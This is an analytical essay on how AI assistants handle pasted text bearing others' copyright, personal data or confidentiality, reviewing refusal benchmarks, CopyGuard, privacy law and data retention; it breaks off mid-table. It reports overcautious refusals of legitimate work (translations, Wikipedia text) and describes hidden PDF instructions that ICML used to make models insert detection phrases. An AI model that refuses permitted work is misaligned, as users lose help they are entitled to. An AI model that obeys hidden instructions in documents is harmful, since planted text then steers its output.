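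Users may dislike being questioned. OpenAI tells the assistant to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", and in the first draft OpenAI wanted refusals to be at most a sentence long and never preachy. Both instructions suggest the company expects questions and lectures to annoy people. They aren't evidence of how people would react to a single question about permission before the assistant did something that could hurt somebody else.

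Legal caution is partly a stated motive. One of OpenAI's goals for the Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. This might explain why the assistant should refuse to provide lyrics when given only a title, even though many users would like them, but may punctuate lyrics that a user pastes. OpenAI made this distinction in May 2024, eighteen months before a Munich court held it responsible for lyrics that its model had supplied in response to titles. OpenAI's stated concern with what the assistant adds leads to the same distinction, so we can't tell from the rule alone which consideration counted for more.

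Developers also have reasons that are neither commercial nor specific to copyright. OpenAI wants to maximise users' autonomy and avoid being paternalistic, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents broad access to AI as a core reason for having the Spec. Someone who sincerely holds these views would be reluctant to make people prove that a letter is theirs before helping them with it.

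A profitable rule can still be a good one, and OpenAI's public arguments are strong enough to justify this rule for proofreading and reformatting, whatever the company's motives. The commercial incentive gives outsiders a reason to examine tasks where those arguments are weak and refusing would drive users away, of which paraphrasing is the clearest example.

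## How models treat pasted text that carries someone else's copyright notice

Models may not follow their developer's instruction to presume the user's rights. Two groups of researchers have tested how models respond when a supplied text carries a copyright notice. Most models did what the user asked with or without a notice, but some of OpenAI's often refused. Both groups treated refusal as the right response, although nothing in their requests showed whether the user had permission.

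### Six models and 43,200 requests

Jialiang Xu, Shenglan Li and colleagues (2024) describe their benchmark in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* as the first of its kind. They took passages of 100 to 1,000 words from 40 sources, including books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation. Each passage appeared with its own copyright notice, with a plain "All Rights Reserved", or with no notice. A simulated user then asked the model to repeat the passage, extract a sentence from it, paraphrase it or translate it. The researchers started with three basic wordings for each task and used a GPT model to produce ten versions of each, for a total of 43,200 requests.

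GPT-4 marked whether each response refused for copyright or ethical reasons. The researchers checked 200 of these labels by hand and agreed with 98% of them.

GPT-4 Turbo, the only proprietary model of the six, refused 53% of requests to repeat a passage, 19% of requests to translate, 5% of requests to extract a sentence and none of the requests to paraphrase. Llama-3 70B refused the next most often, between 4% and 22% of requests depending on the task. The other four models refused at most 11% of requests for any task.

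The type of notice made almost no difference to five of the six models. The researchers measured its effect with ROUGE, a score for how much of the original wording reappears in the response. The sixth model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored lower when the passage carried "All Rights Reserved" and slightly lower still when the passage carried its own full notice.

The refusal rates probably come from far fewer than 43,200 responses. Llama-3 8B's four rates exactly match 12, 4, 2 and 1 refusals out of 108, and most of the other rates also fit a total of about 108. If GPT-4 Turbo's 53% also comes from about 108 responses, it has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

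ROUGE scores could also be misleading. When asked to repeat a passage, one model named the book it seemed to come from and asked if that was correct. Its response scored very low, although it hadn't refused. Another model declined to repeat a text because it might be copyrighted and offered an original story instead, but then reproduced most of the text.

Jialiang Xu and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 Turbo more cautious. They added either the word "copyrighted" to the request or a warning, repeated up to ten times, not to follow instructions about copyrighted content. Both reduced copying, and the warning had the larger effect. In one example, a user asked the model to reword a "copyrighted paragraph", and it replied that it could not create copyrighted content.

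### Text inside pictures

In *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), Naen Xu, Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The user supplied a picture of text and asked for one of the same four tasks. The text came from 250 books, news articles, song lyrics and pages of software documentation. Some requests had no copyright notice. In the rest, the notice was typed alongside the picture or printed inside it, and was either the source's own or a general "All rights reserved". With ten wordings for each task, this made 50,000 pairs of pictures and requests.

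The table gives refusal rates for the four commercial models. The first five columns cover text without a notice, and the last covers text with the source's own notice typed alongside it.

| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average, no notice | Average, own notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 29% |
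| Claude 3.7 | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The other eight were smaller models that anyone can download. None of them refused more than 14% of requests for any task when the pasted text had no copyright notice.

GPT-4o's refusals are surprising given OpenAI's own policy. Naen Xu and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, six months after OpenAI, in its first Model Spec, told its assistant never to refuse to translate text that a user had supplied. They quote the Spec's rule on respecting creators to support their scoring, but they don't discuss the exception for supplied text.

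Notices had the clearest effect on Claude 3.7, whose average refusal rate quadrupled when the source's own notice appeared beside the picture. A generally worded notice had a smaller effect. Printing the notice inside the picture, where a scanned page would normally have it, left GPT-4o's average almost unchanged at 62% to 63%.

The low refusal rates of the smaller models may even be too high. GPT-4 again did the scoring, with instructions to count an irrelevant answer as an indirect refusal. A model that couldn't read the picture and wrote about something else could therefore be scored as respecting copyright. Human labels matched GPT-4's in 99% of 300 sampled cases, but this agreement doesn't remove the problem if the human labelers used the same definition.

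Newer models have superseded all of those in both studies, so the figures are a poor guide to what an assistant would do today.

### How CopyGuard works

Naen Xu and colleagues responded to these results by building CopyGuard, a filter that warns a model about possible infringement. It has four steps:

1. Software extracts the text from the picture and looks for signs such as "©" or "All Rights Reserved". If it finds one, CopyGuard treats the text as copyrighted.
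2. If there is no notice, CopyGuard searches the web for the source, and a DeepSeek model with access to search results checks whether the work is still in copyright.
3. At the same time, the vision-language model assesses the user's request. Its instructions include three examples, in which rephrasing and translating count as infringing and summarising does not. If it considers a request risky, it suggests a safer one, such as a summary.
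4. If the work is in copyright and the request is risky, CopyGuard gives the model a warning with the reason, and the model answers again.

CopyGuard warns the model but doesn't block the request, so the model can still comply. For text without a notice, the average refusal rate rose from 7% to 64% for Claude 3.7, from 1% to 62% for Gemini 2.0 and from 62% to 77% for GPT-4o. All four commercial models refused every request to repeat a text. The effect on other tasks was uneven. Claude and Gemini still refused only about a quarter of requests to extract a sentence, and GPT-4o's refusal rate for translations fell from 95% to 87%.

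The researchers also checked whether CopyGuard caused refusals of harmless requests. They tried 80 requests of the original kinds on material that wasn't copyrighted, and 80 requests for summaries, comments, the author's name or background information on material that was. There were no refusals in either set. The itemised results are for LLaVA-1.5 7B, one of the small models, and no refusals in 80 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 4%.

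Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, worked less well. Naen Xu and colleagues report that models fine-tuned to be more aware of copyright still couldn't judge whether a work was protected, and often rejected whatever material they received, including in legitimate tasks.

Both groups caution that their materials and requests don't cover every situation. The 2024 study mainly used small models because of limited resources. CopyGuard adds overhead and depends on online services, and stored search results can go out of date.

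### Tests of newer models

No published study appears to have tested how models released in 2026 treat pasted text with copyright notices. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) reports the closest experiment, on 11 models released up to December 2025. The models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out a task. Each had to choose a picture for a website, an item of merchandise or an investor presentation. They chose from 100 public-domain photographs and 100 similar ones from a commercial picture agency, and could tell which was which by opening a file that contained the copyright notice.

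When the request didn't mention copyright, the models chose an agency picture in 38% to 50% of runs. Picking at random would give 50%. When told to respect copyright, the models chose one in 10% to 25% of runs. People doing the same tasks chose one about 36% of the time without the instruction and 0% to 7% of the time with it.

The researchers examined 100 of the runs in which an agent chose an agency picture. In about 45 of them, the agent had never opened the notice. In others, it had read the notice but reasoned that the user must already have the rights because the picture was in the project folder. Hui and colleagues call this reasoning "contextual entitlement" and classify it as a mistake, but it is essentially the presumption that users have authority over the material they supply.

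A copyright notice doesn't rule out a licence, and the researchers had licensed the agency pictures for the experiment. Their scoring is still reasonable here, because the agent could choose a similar free picture with almost no inconvenience to the user. A user who wants a particular chapter translated, however, can't substitute a different one.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested how well models judge their own certainty, offers a smaller hint about newer models. Some of its questions required looking up words in existing works. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models declined some of these, mostly because they wouldn't reproduce copyrighted text, while Anthropic's models and Gemini 3 models almost never declined. This suggests that developers still differed in how cautious they made their models, but the users in this test hadn't pasted in the works.

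### Problems with counting refusals

If refusals count as respect for copyright, a model that refuses every time gets a perfect score. Neither benchmark includes cases where the user wrote the text or has a licence for it, so neither can show whether a particular refusal was right.

Both groups say they didn't apply the law strictly. They counted all four tasks as potentially infringing because people can use them to redistribute work without permission. But whether a translation needs permission depends largely on what the user does with it. Extracting meant copying out a single sentence, which few rights holders would object to. Repeating a pasted passage only returns words the user already has, though with a picture the user also gets a version they can edit. GPT-4o refused most requests to repeat a passage but rarely refused to paraphrase, although paraphrasing helps a plagiarist most.

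Some of the material was also free to use. One of the 40 sources in the 2024 study was documentation for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Its notice put the page under a Creative Commons licence, which lets people copy a work on stated conditions, but the study still counted a refusal to repeat the page in the model's favour. The 2025 study's list of protected books includes *Peter Pan*, whose author died in 1937, though the researchers may have used a later adaptation with its own copyright.

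Models have also refused in this way outside the two benchmarks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes cited copyright and refused when given text from Wikipedia and asked to repeat it. The paper calls these refusals overly cautious because of the text's source. Wikipedia lets anyone copy its text if they follow its licence. The two benchmark studies would have scored the same refusals as successes.

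An invented example shows how much this can distort a ranking. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who ask for a translation are entitled to it. A model that refuses 95% of requests, whoever is asking, refuses 76 entitled users and helps one who isn't entitled. A model that refuses 1% refuses about one entitled user and helps about 20 who aren't. The benchmarks would rank the first model far above the second, but with these numbers the first is better only if helping a user who isn't entitled does more than four times as much harm as refusing one who is.

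Counting refusals causes the same problem in other fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research questions, and three refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless prompts and 52% of the borderline ones, so its high refusal rate did not show that it could recognise risk.

The two copyright studies are more convincing about text that a system retrieves for itself. Both groups also had in mind assistants that search the web and add what they find to the model's input. The user may never have had access to that text, so a model that repeats all of it could be supplying a new copy. This makes refusing easier to defend, but the researchers used the same requests and scoring for retrieved and pasted text.

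The finding that many models ignored notices is also hard to interpret, because a model would produce the same translation whether it overlooked the notice, presumed permission or was indifferent to the owner.

### An author whose chapter bears her own notice

Suppose a novelist uploads a picture of a page from her published novel, with "©" and her name at the bottom. She asks for a French translation to send to a publisher in Paris. She never sold the copyright or the translation rights, so she doesn't need anyone's permission.

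If the assistant uses CopyGuard, the first step finds the "©" and correctly treats the page as copyrighted. The third step classifies the user's request to translate it as infringing, because its instructions list translation as an example. CopyGuard then warns the model that the translation may infringe copyright. None of the steps checks whether the user is the person named in the notice. The model may refuse and offer her a summary, which doesn't help a publisher who wants to read her prose.

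Removing the notice probably wouldn't help, because the second step would search for the text, find the novel and classify it as in copyright. An unpublished draft without a notice would be more likely to get through, since the search would find nothing. CopyGuard is therefore most likely to obstruct authors who have published their work and marked it as theirs.

If she added "I wrote this" to her request, the model that assesses the request would receive that claim, but its instructions concern verbatim copying and fair use and don't mention authors. The model might accept her claim anyway, but the researchers didn't test this.

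Their check for unwanted refusals couldn't have revealed the problem. It covered all kinds of requests on non-copyrighted content, but only harmless requests on copyrighted content. The novelist's page is copyrighted and her request is on the risky list, so the check missed cases like hers, as well as cases like the student who wants his own unsigned essay paraphrased. Copyright doesn't depend on a notice, so "non-copyrighted content" excludes nearly everything most people have ever written.

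### A better experiment

A fairer test could work like the earlier one with the client list, changing only what the user says about their rights. The researchers could commission new short stories, so that none would be in any model's training data, and put a copyright notice in an invented author's name on each. Every user would ask for a French translation to publish on a website, because a translation for private use might not need permission.

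| What the user says | Right response | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| "I wrote this and own the copyright, so I don't need permission." | Translate | Refusing |
| "I didn't write this, but the copyright owner has given me permission." | Translate | Refusing |
| "I didn't write this, and the copyright owner has refused permission." | Decline | Translating |
| Nothing about rights | Disputed | None: compare with the other rows |

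All three statements contain the words "copyright" and "permission", because models may react to the words themselves. The word "copyrighted" alone reduced copying in the 2024 study. In Hui and colleagues' experiment, the proprietary models chose fewer agency pictures when the user told them not to worry about licences than when the user didn't mention the subject. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that any mention of copyright makes a model more careful. If only some of the statements used these words, a difference in refusals might be due to the words and not to who had permission.

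The results should give separate error rates for refusing authors and licensees and for translating for users whom the owner has refused permission. A model that always refuses or always translates would then have a 100% error rate on one of the two, whereas existing benchmarks would give a perfect score to a model that always refuses. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to flawed inputs, already reports both refusals of flawed inputs and unfounded refusals of valid ones.

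The model presumes that users have rights if it treats the silent users like the authors, and presumes the opposite if it treats them like the users whom the owner has turned down. Repeating the experiment without the notice would show how the notice affects the model's responses. A notice might reasonably make the model more cautious with silent users, but it shouldn't lead to more refusals for people who have explained that they are the author or have a licence.

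The scoring should also distinguish between a plain translation, a translation with a reminder about permission, and a question to the user. A reminder may be the most sensible response to a user who says nothing about permission, and a score that recorded only refusals would miss it. The researchers should repeat the test with proofreading and paraphrasing, since a sensible model would be less strict about proofreading. They would need a few hundred stories for each row. With 400, a refusal rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

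Because all the statements in the experiment are true, a model could get a perfect score by believing every user. The test would therefore show whether a model responds properly to what users tell it, not how well it handles users who lie. Knowing how people handle the same requests would also help. Hui and colleagues compared their agents with 176 people, none of whom had legal training for the task. Professional translators would make a good comparison, since they also receive texts from strangers and have to decide when to ask about the rights.

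## Other people's personal and confidential information in pasted documents

The people with the most to lose when someone pastes a document into an AI assistant often own no part of it, so a copyright notice won't identify them. Suppose a woman pastes in the messages from a family group chat and asks for a summary of what her relatives decided about her father's care. She wrote only some of the messages, but a private summary does little harm to anyone's copyright. However, the chat mentions her father's diagnosis and her brother's debts, and neither man agreed to share those facts with a technology company.

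If she had written about the debts in her own diary, she would own the text, but her brother would have the same complaint. Conversely, if her former husband sends her a threatening letter, he owns the copyright in it, but that is a poor reason for an assistant to refuse to help her answer it.

Researchers use the term interdependent privacy when one person's privacy depends on what other people share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives contact lists, group photographs and recorded meetings as examples, and mentions a journalist who gave a chatbot other people's WhatsApp messages to get help with an article.

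### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that doesn't depend on ownership. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Hussain and colleagues describe each flow by five features: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the condition on which it is passed on, called the transmission principle. For example, if a patient tells a doctor in confidence about a drinking problem, the doctor may tell a specialist who is treating the patient, but not the patient's employer.

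Sharing a fact can therefore be wrong even if the fact isn't secret. Every member of a tennis club may have the treasurer's phone number, but the treasurer can still object if one of them gives it to a debt collector.

When a user pastes a document, the provider receives it before the model processes it. The assistant can therefore influence only what information the user may later pass on by sharing its output.

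Users don't always think of the provider as a recipient. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) applied contextual integrity to what disabled people tell chatbots, and one of its themes is called "One Chat, Two Recipients". Some participants treated the assistant as a helper that wouldn't judge them and told it more than they would tell people, while others had the company in mind. The participants could weigh the risk because they were disclosing facts about themselves, but the brother with the debts doesn't get that choice.

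The theory gives less guidance where norms haven't settled. People disagree about whether pasting a friend's email into a chatbot is more like running a spell-checker over it or showing it to a stranger. Existing norms can also be bad, as when a company expects its staff to keep quiet about a bullying manager. Nissenbaum argues that a flow of information that breaks an established norm can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the norm does. On those grounds, an employee who pastes in the manager's abusive messages to ask what she can do has a strong case, even though he would object.

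*Whistledown* (2025) uses the term "teaspilling" for prompts in which users discuss colleagues, friends or partners by name, often to get advice about a conflict. People have long shown letters to someone they trust before replying, and an assistant that refused to read anything about an absent person would be useless for this. Presuming in the user's favour is sensible when they want advice about correspondence they have received.

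### The directory

A long list of names and phone numbers that has lost its columns is a harder case. The user who wants it turned into a spreadsheet could be the secretary of a tennis club or a salesman who is leaving his firm.

| | Club secretary | Departing salesman |
|---|---|---|
| People concerned | Members | His employer's clients |
| Information | Names and phone numbers | Names and phone numbers |
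| Why they gave it | To hear about club business | To deal with the employer |
| Who gets the spreadsheet | The club's committee | A rival firm |
| Does the later flow fit the norms? | Yes | No |

The secretary and the salesman differ in why people gave them their numbers and in who will receive the result, but the assistant can't see either of these things. Ownership doesn't distinguish the two users, because the secretary may own nothing in the list and the salesman may have compiled his himself.

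OpenAI's Model Spec includes a very similar case, in which a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a CSV spreadsheet with just each person's name, class year and phone number. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

There is a good case for this. Reunion organisers and class secretaries need such files. OpenAI's general arguments for transforming supplied material apply well here, since the user already has every number and ordinary software could extract the columns. The new file may also contain less personal information than the directory, which may list addresses or employers as well as the three fields the user asked for.

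The case against is that a spreadsheet makes different things easy. A PDF directory suits a graduate who wants to look up an old friend, but a spreadsheet can go straight into a program that texts or calls everyone on it, and a fraudster could sort it by class year to find the oldest graduates. Collecting scattered facts in one convenient place can similarly be an intrusion in itself. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that people have a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even if each entry is already public somewhere.

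The size of the list matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse does 0.01 units of harm to each person listed, that the assistant's help accounts for three-tenths of that harm, and that refusing an entitled user does 1 unit of harm. For a club of 40 members, the assistant should help unless the user is more than 89% likely to lack authority. For a directory of 5,000 graduates, the threshold is about 6%, so for the assistant to help, the developer would need to think that at least 94% of the people who upload such a directory are entitled to the spreadsheet.

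The existence of other software changes this less than OpenAI suggests. It reduces the harm that the assistant adds, but it also reduces what an honest user loses if the assistant refuses, since that user can use the same software. If it halves both, the threshold stays the same. The estimate of harm matters more. If misuse usually means one unwanted call, 0.01 may be far too high, and if it means defrauding elderly graduates, 0.01 is too low.

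OpenAI mostly deals with mass contact outside the model. Its usage policies ban spamming and scamming, but the company says such violations are hard to address through the model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with the output. The model should still refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, even if it would have given someone else the same information. It should therefore refuse a salesman who explains that he copied the list after his employer told him to delete it, but it will make the spreadsheet for one who doesn't mention this.

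OpenAI's answer is reasonable for the example as written, which includes no sign of misuse.

### Whether models notice the other people

An assistant can weigh the interests of people in a document only if it notices them. Hussain and colleagues tested eight openly available models on 97 invented scenarios about group chats, shared calendars, contact lists and similar material. They asked the models who was involved, whether the information concerned several people, and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

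Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% when asked who was affected besides the main person. Five scored below 77% on whether the sharing was appropriate, while the two largest Qwen models scored between 91% and 96%.

Those high scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer about sharing was always no. The largest Qwen model identified the other people affected in under two-thirds of cases, so it may have objected without working out whom the sharing would hurt. The same model wrote the scenarios and acted as one of the two judges, though the researchers repeated part of the test with scenarios from a Claude model to check for bias. The models date from 2024. The researchers also cite earlier work in which models' answers to privacy questions poorly predicted what the models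 did when carrying out tasks.

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment in a shared virtual world where one agent had access to two people's profiles. When one person asked about a fact the other had never mentioned aloud, the agent disclosed it 47.5% of the time. An instruction to use only what a person had said aloud reduced this to 24.4%. A stricter instruction, which described each profile as confidential to its owner, reduced it to 8.8%.

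With the stricter instruction, the agent also answered only 20.5% of the questions whose answers were public, compared with 61.5% with the milder instruction and 75% with no privacy instruction. The milder instruction is closer to contextual integrity because it refers to how the information had already been shared, but it still let through about half of the original disclosures. A developer who wrote a blanket rule against discussing third parties could expect better protection but many useless refusals.

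### Data protection duties

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most digital handling of information about identifiable people, whoever owns the document it appears in. It exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes, and its preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples, so the woman who pastes in her family's chat to help care for her father probably has no duties under the GDPR.

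The exemption is narrow. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that it didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who posted details about fellow parishioners on a public web page. In 2018 the court held that it didn't cover notes Jehovah's Witnesses took about people they visited while preaching. By the same reasoning, a secretary who handles members' numbers for a club is probably outside the exemption, and the salesman certainly is. According to the preamble, companies that provide the means for household processing remain bound by the GDPR, so the woman's exemption doesn't cover the provider.

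Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal information is processed. A processor handles that information on the controller's instructions. When a firm buys a business account, the firm is normally the controller of the personal information its staff paste, and the provider is its processor under a contract. With a consumer account, the provider is normally a controller itself, and it clearly decides why the information is processed if it uses conversations to train its models.

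The type of account can matter more than the text. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) describes an employee who pastes in a customer's support ticket for a summary, including the customer's name, email address and account number. If the employee uses the firm's own account, the firm may have made proper arrangements for this. If the employee uses a personal account, the customer's details go to another company that has no contract with the firm to protect them.

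The salesman is in a worse position. Once he uses the client list for his own purposes, he becomes a controller and needs a lawful basis for using it. In the UK, knowingly obtaining personal data without the controller's consent can also be a crime. In 2016 the country's data protection regulator prosecuted a man who had emailed himself the details of 957 clients before he joined a rival waste company. The court fined him £300.

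#### Terms of service and the ChatGPT taskforce

A provider might argue that its terms make users responsible for what they paste. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). According to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, the taskforce wrote that responsibility for complying with the GDPR "should not be transferred to data subjects" by a clause making them responsible for their chat inputs. (Data subjects are the people whom the information concerns.)

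In a passage quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce reasoned that a company offering ChatGPT to the public should assume that people will "sooner or later input personal data". If that data then becomes part of the model and reaches other users, OpenAI remains responsible and shouldn't argue that its rules prohibited the input.

The law firm William Fry reads this as essentially a ban on such clauses. Under a narrower reading, a provider could keep the clause and claim against a user who breaks it, but couldn't use it as a defence when a regulator investigates. Either way, the clause doesn't bind the brother in the group chat. The taskforce's views were preliminary and don't settle what a provider owes someone who appears in another person's document.

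When a user pastes her brother's personal information into a chat, the GDPR's general rules are hard to apply to him. A controller that gets someone's information from another source must normally tell that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provider usually has no way to contact the brother and would have to study the chat more closely to find one. He can ask the provider to erase his information, but only if he knows his sister pasted it in.

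In December 2024, the EDPB said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to examine each case, so personal data from a pasted letter could remain subject to the GDPR after training. Three days later, Italy's regulator published a decision fining OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It found violations of the rules on lawful basis, transparency and reporting data breaches, among others (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI said it would appeal. The regulator held the provider responsible, not its users, though the case wasn't about pasted documents.

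The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy rules apply to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so a nurse who pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account may break them, but a friend of the patient who does the same would not.

### What can happen to a document after someone pastes it

The provider may keep the document for a long time. In 2025 OpenAI normally removed a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it, but it could keep an undeleted conversation indefinitely. That year Anthropic started keeping consumers' conversations for up to five years if they agreed to let it train on them, and for 30 days after deletion if they didn't.

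Providers can also train models on users' conversations. Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in 2024, and most didn't know this or that they could opt out. About half said they removed sensitive details before sending a message. A model is unlikely to memorise a letter that appears once in its training data, but the people mentioned in the letter still have no say in whether it is used.

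Employees and contractors may also read some conversations. In 2025 Google told Gemini's users that human reviewers saw a sample of their conversations, that it could keep those conversations for up to three years, and that users shouldn't enter anything confidential. A user who follows that advice won't paste in a client's contract, but Google doesn't warn the client.

Some chatbot sites also send the text to other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined traffic from chatbot websites and found that Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how visitors use a site, received readable conversations from Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark. All three sites' privacy policies named some outside companies but not Clarity. Private or temporary chat modes reduced what outside companies received. DuckAI, a chatbot that doesn't track its users, removed users' IP addresses before passing requests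 to AI providers.

Lawsuits can override a provider's normal practice for deleting and sharing conversations. In May 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That ongoing requirement ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. If a user had pasted a friend's messages into one of those conversations, the friend had no part in the case and probably doesn't know about it.

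Removing identifying details from a pasted document only partly protects the people it describes. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed every message in which the users directly described themselves. They then had a model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many of its guesses relied on stereotypes, and it misidentified half of the women as men.

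These guesses were about users and drew on months of messages, so they don't show how easily a stranger could identify someone in a single document. A relative or colleague might find it much easier. If somebody deleted every person's name from the family chat, anyone who knew the family would still recognize it from the father's illness, the name of his care home and the size of his son's debts.

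### How often users disclose other people's information

Personal information is common in conversations with chatbots, but the available figures mostly combine the user's own information with other people's. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million donated ChatGPT messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 51% of conversations about health and more than half of those about mental health.

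*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for personal health information in about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations and found it in 21%. In 632 conversations, the text included clinical identifiers such as a medical record number or patient ID. These could have come from patients pasting in their own test results or from hospital staff pasting in documents about other people, and the count doesn't separate the two.

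The distinction is difficult to draw from text alone, as Mireshghallah and colleagues found with the emails quoted in WildChat. "She was diagnosed in March" could be about the user's mother, a patient or a character in a novel. A better method would be to ask people who donate their chat histories to mark the passages about others and say whether those people knew their information was being shared. Until someone does this, we know little more than that users disclose other people's information often enough for researchers to keep finding examples.

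### A manuscript under review

A document can be confidential without containing personal information. Scientific conferences send submitted papers to reviewers, who must normally keep them to themselves until publication. A reviewer might upload a paper to an assistant only to get help with a difficult proof. She got the paper lawfully, but it isn't hers and she agreed not to share it.

Conferences disagree about what this condition should allow. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers use language models as long as they disclosed it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies that year. Policy A banned language models from reviewing altogether. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but only if the paper's authors consented. Uploading a paper could therefore be a breach in one case and acceptable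 in another, depending on what the authors and the reviewer had agreed to. Copyright can't explain this difference, because the authors own both papers, but contextual integrity can, because only the transmission principle has changed.

ICML also tested whether reviewers kept their word. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every submission, where a model would read them but a person wouldn't. The instructions told the model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. People then checked every suspicious review.

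They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A and used a model anyway, in 795 reviews. Of them, 51 had done so in more than half of their reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, because it requires authors to review in return for having their own work considered. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that breaking the policy on language models could lead to rejection.

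The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share among reviews written under Policy A must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use a model. The method missed many cases, because it worked only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, the model followed the hidden instructions and the reviewer left the phrases in. Most of the models the organisers tried followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

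The numbers are weaker evidence about confidentiality. The organisers were checking whether reviewers had broken a promise not to use a model, and a model running on a reviewer's own computer would have left the same phrases without sending the manuscript to anyone. Many reviewers probably used an online assistant, but the test couldn't distinguish them from reviewers who ran a model locally.

An assistant that receives such a manuscript can often tell that it is under review, but it is harder to tell whether the user is a reviewer or an author. ICML's template for submissions prints "Do not distribute" at the bottom of the first page, but the authors' own copy has the same footer, and authors paste in their drafts for proofreading. A request to "write a review of this paper" could also come from an author, since authors ask for practice reviews before they submit. Anonymous submissions leave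 out the authors' names, so the assistant couldn't check whether the user is an author even if it knew the user's name.

Refusing to write the review might protect the authors from a careless one, though it wouldn't restore the manuscript's confidentiality. If the user says that the conference has banned language models, the assistant has good reason to decline. If the user says only that they are a reviewer, the assistant doesn't know which policy applies, and refusing could deny help to someone whose use of a language model the authors had approved.

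## Photographs of people and the consent of the person pictured

Guests at a party seldom agree with the photographer on how pictures of them may be used, whereas a conference can set written rules for what reviewers may do with a manuscript. If someone later uploads a party picture to an AI assistant, there is no written policy showing what the guests accepted.

### Three permissions for one photograph

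Editing a photograph can require three permissions. The photographer, or whoever now owns the copyright, controls copying and adaptation. The person pictured may have a say over how their likeness is used. The user also needs a right to hold the file, which someone who secretly copied it from a guest's phone doesn't have.

The copyright owner's permission and the consent of the person pictured are separate, and a user may have only one of them. Photographers have sued celebrities who posted paparazzi pictures of themselves, because appearing in a picture doesn't give a person the copyright. A company that buys a licence from a picture agency has the copyright owner's permission and a file without a watermark, but the woman in the picture may never have agreed to appear in a drug advertisement.

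The consent of the person pictured is easiest to overlook when the user took the picture, because that settles the question of copyright and usually the one about the file. But a photographer can't consent for somebody else. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), a photographer at a clinic had taken pictures of a newborn baby without asking his parents, who then wanted the negatives. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Greek courts had failed to protect the baby's private life, and that people may object when others keep or reproduce their image. Under a narrower rule in British copyright law, a couple who commission wedding photographs for private use, for example, can stop the photographer from publishing them, even if the photographer owns the copyright.

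A person's consent also covers only that person and the use they agreed to. If the user appears in the party photograph, she can agree to changes to her own face but not to her friend's. Her friend may have been happy to pose and still object to a version that shows him drunk. Parents can usually consent to ordinary pictures of their children, but nobody can consent to a sexual picture of a child.

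German law generally requires people to get consent from the person pictured before publishing a portrait, while many US states let people object mainly to commercial uses of their likeness. Someone who brightens a friend's picture and keeps it at home will seldom break these rules. For private edits, the assistant is therefore often weighing an interest of the person pictured that the law doesn't protect.

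### The party photograph, edit by edit

The user asked the assistant to brighten and tidy a photograph of two guests, but did not say who took it or who was in it. Other edits to the same photograph would raise different objections.

| Edit | Possible objection from the photographer | Possible objection from a guest | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
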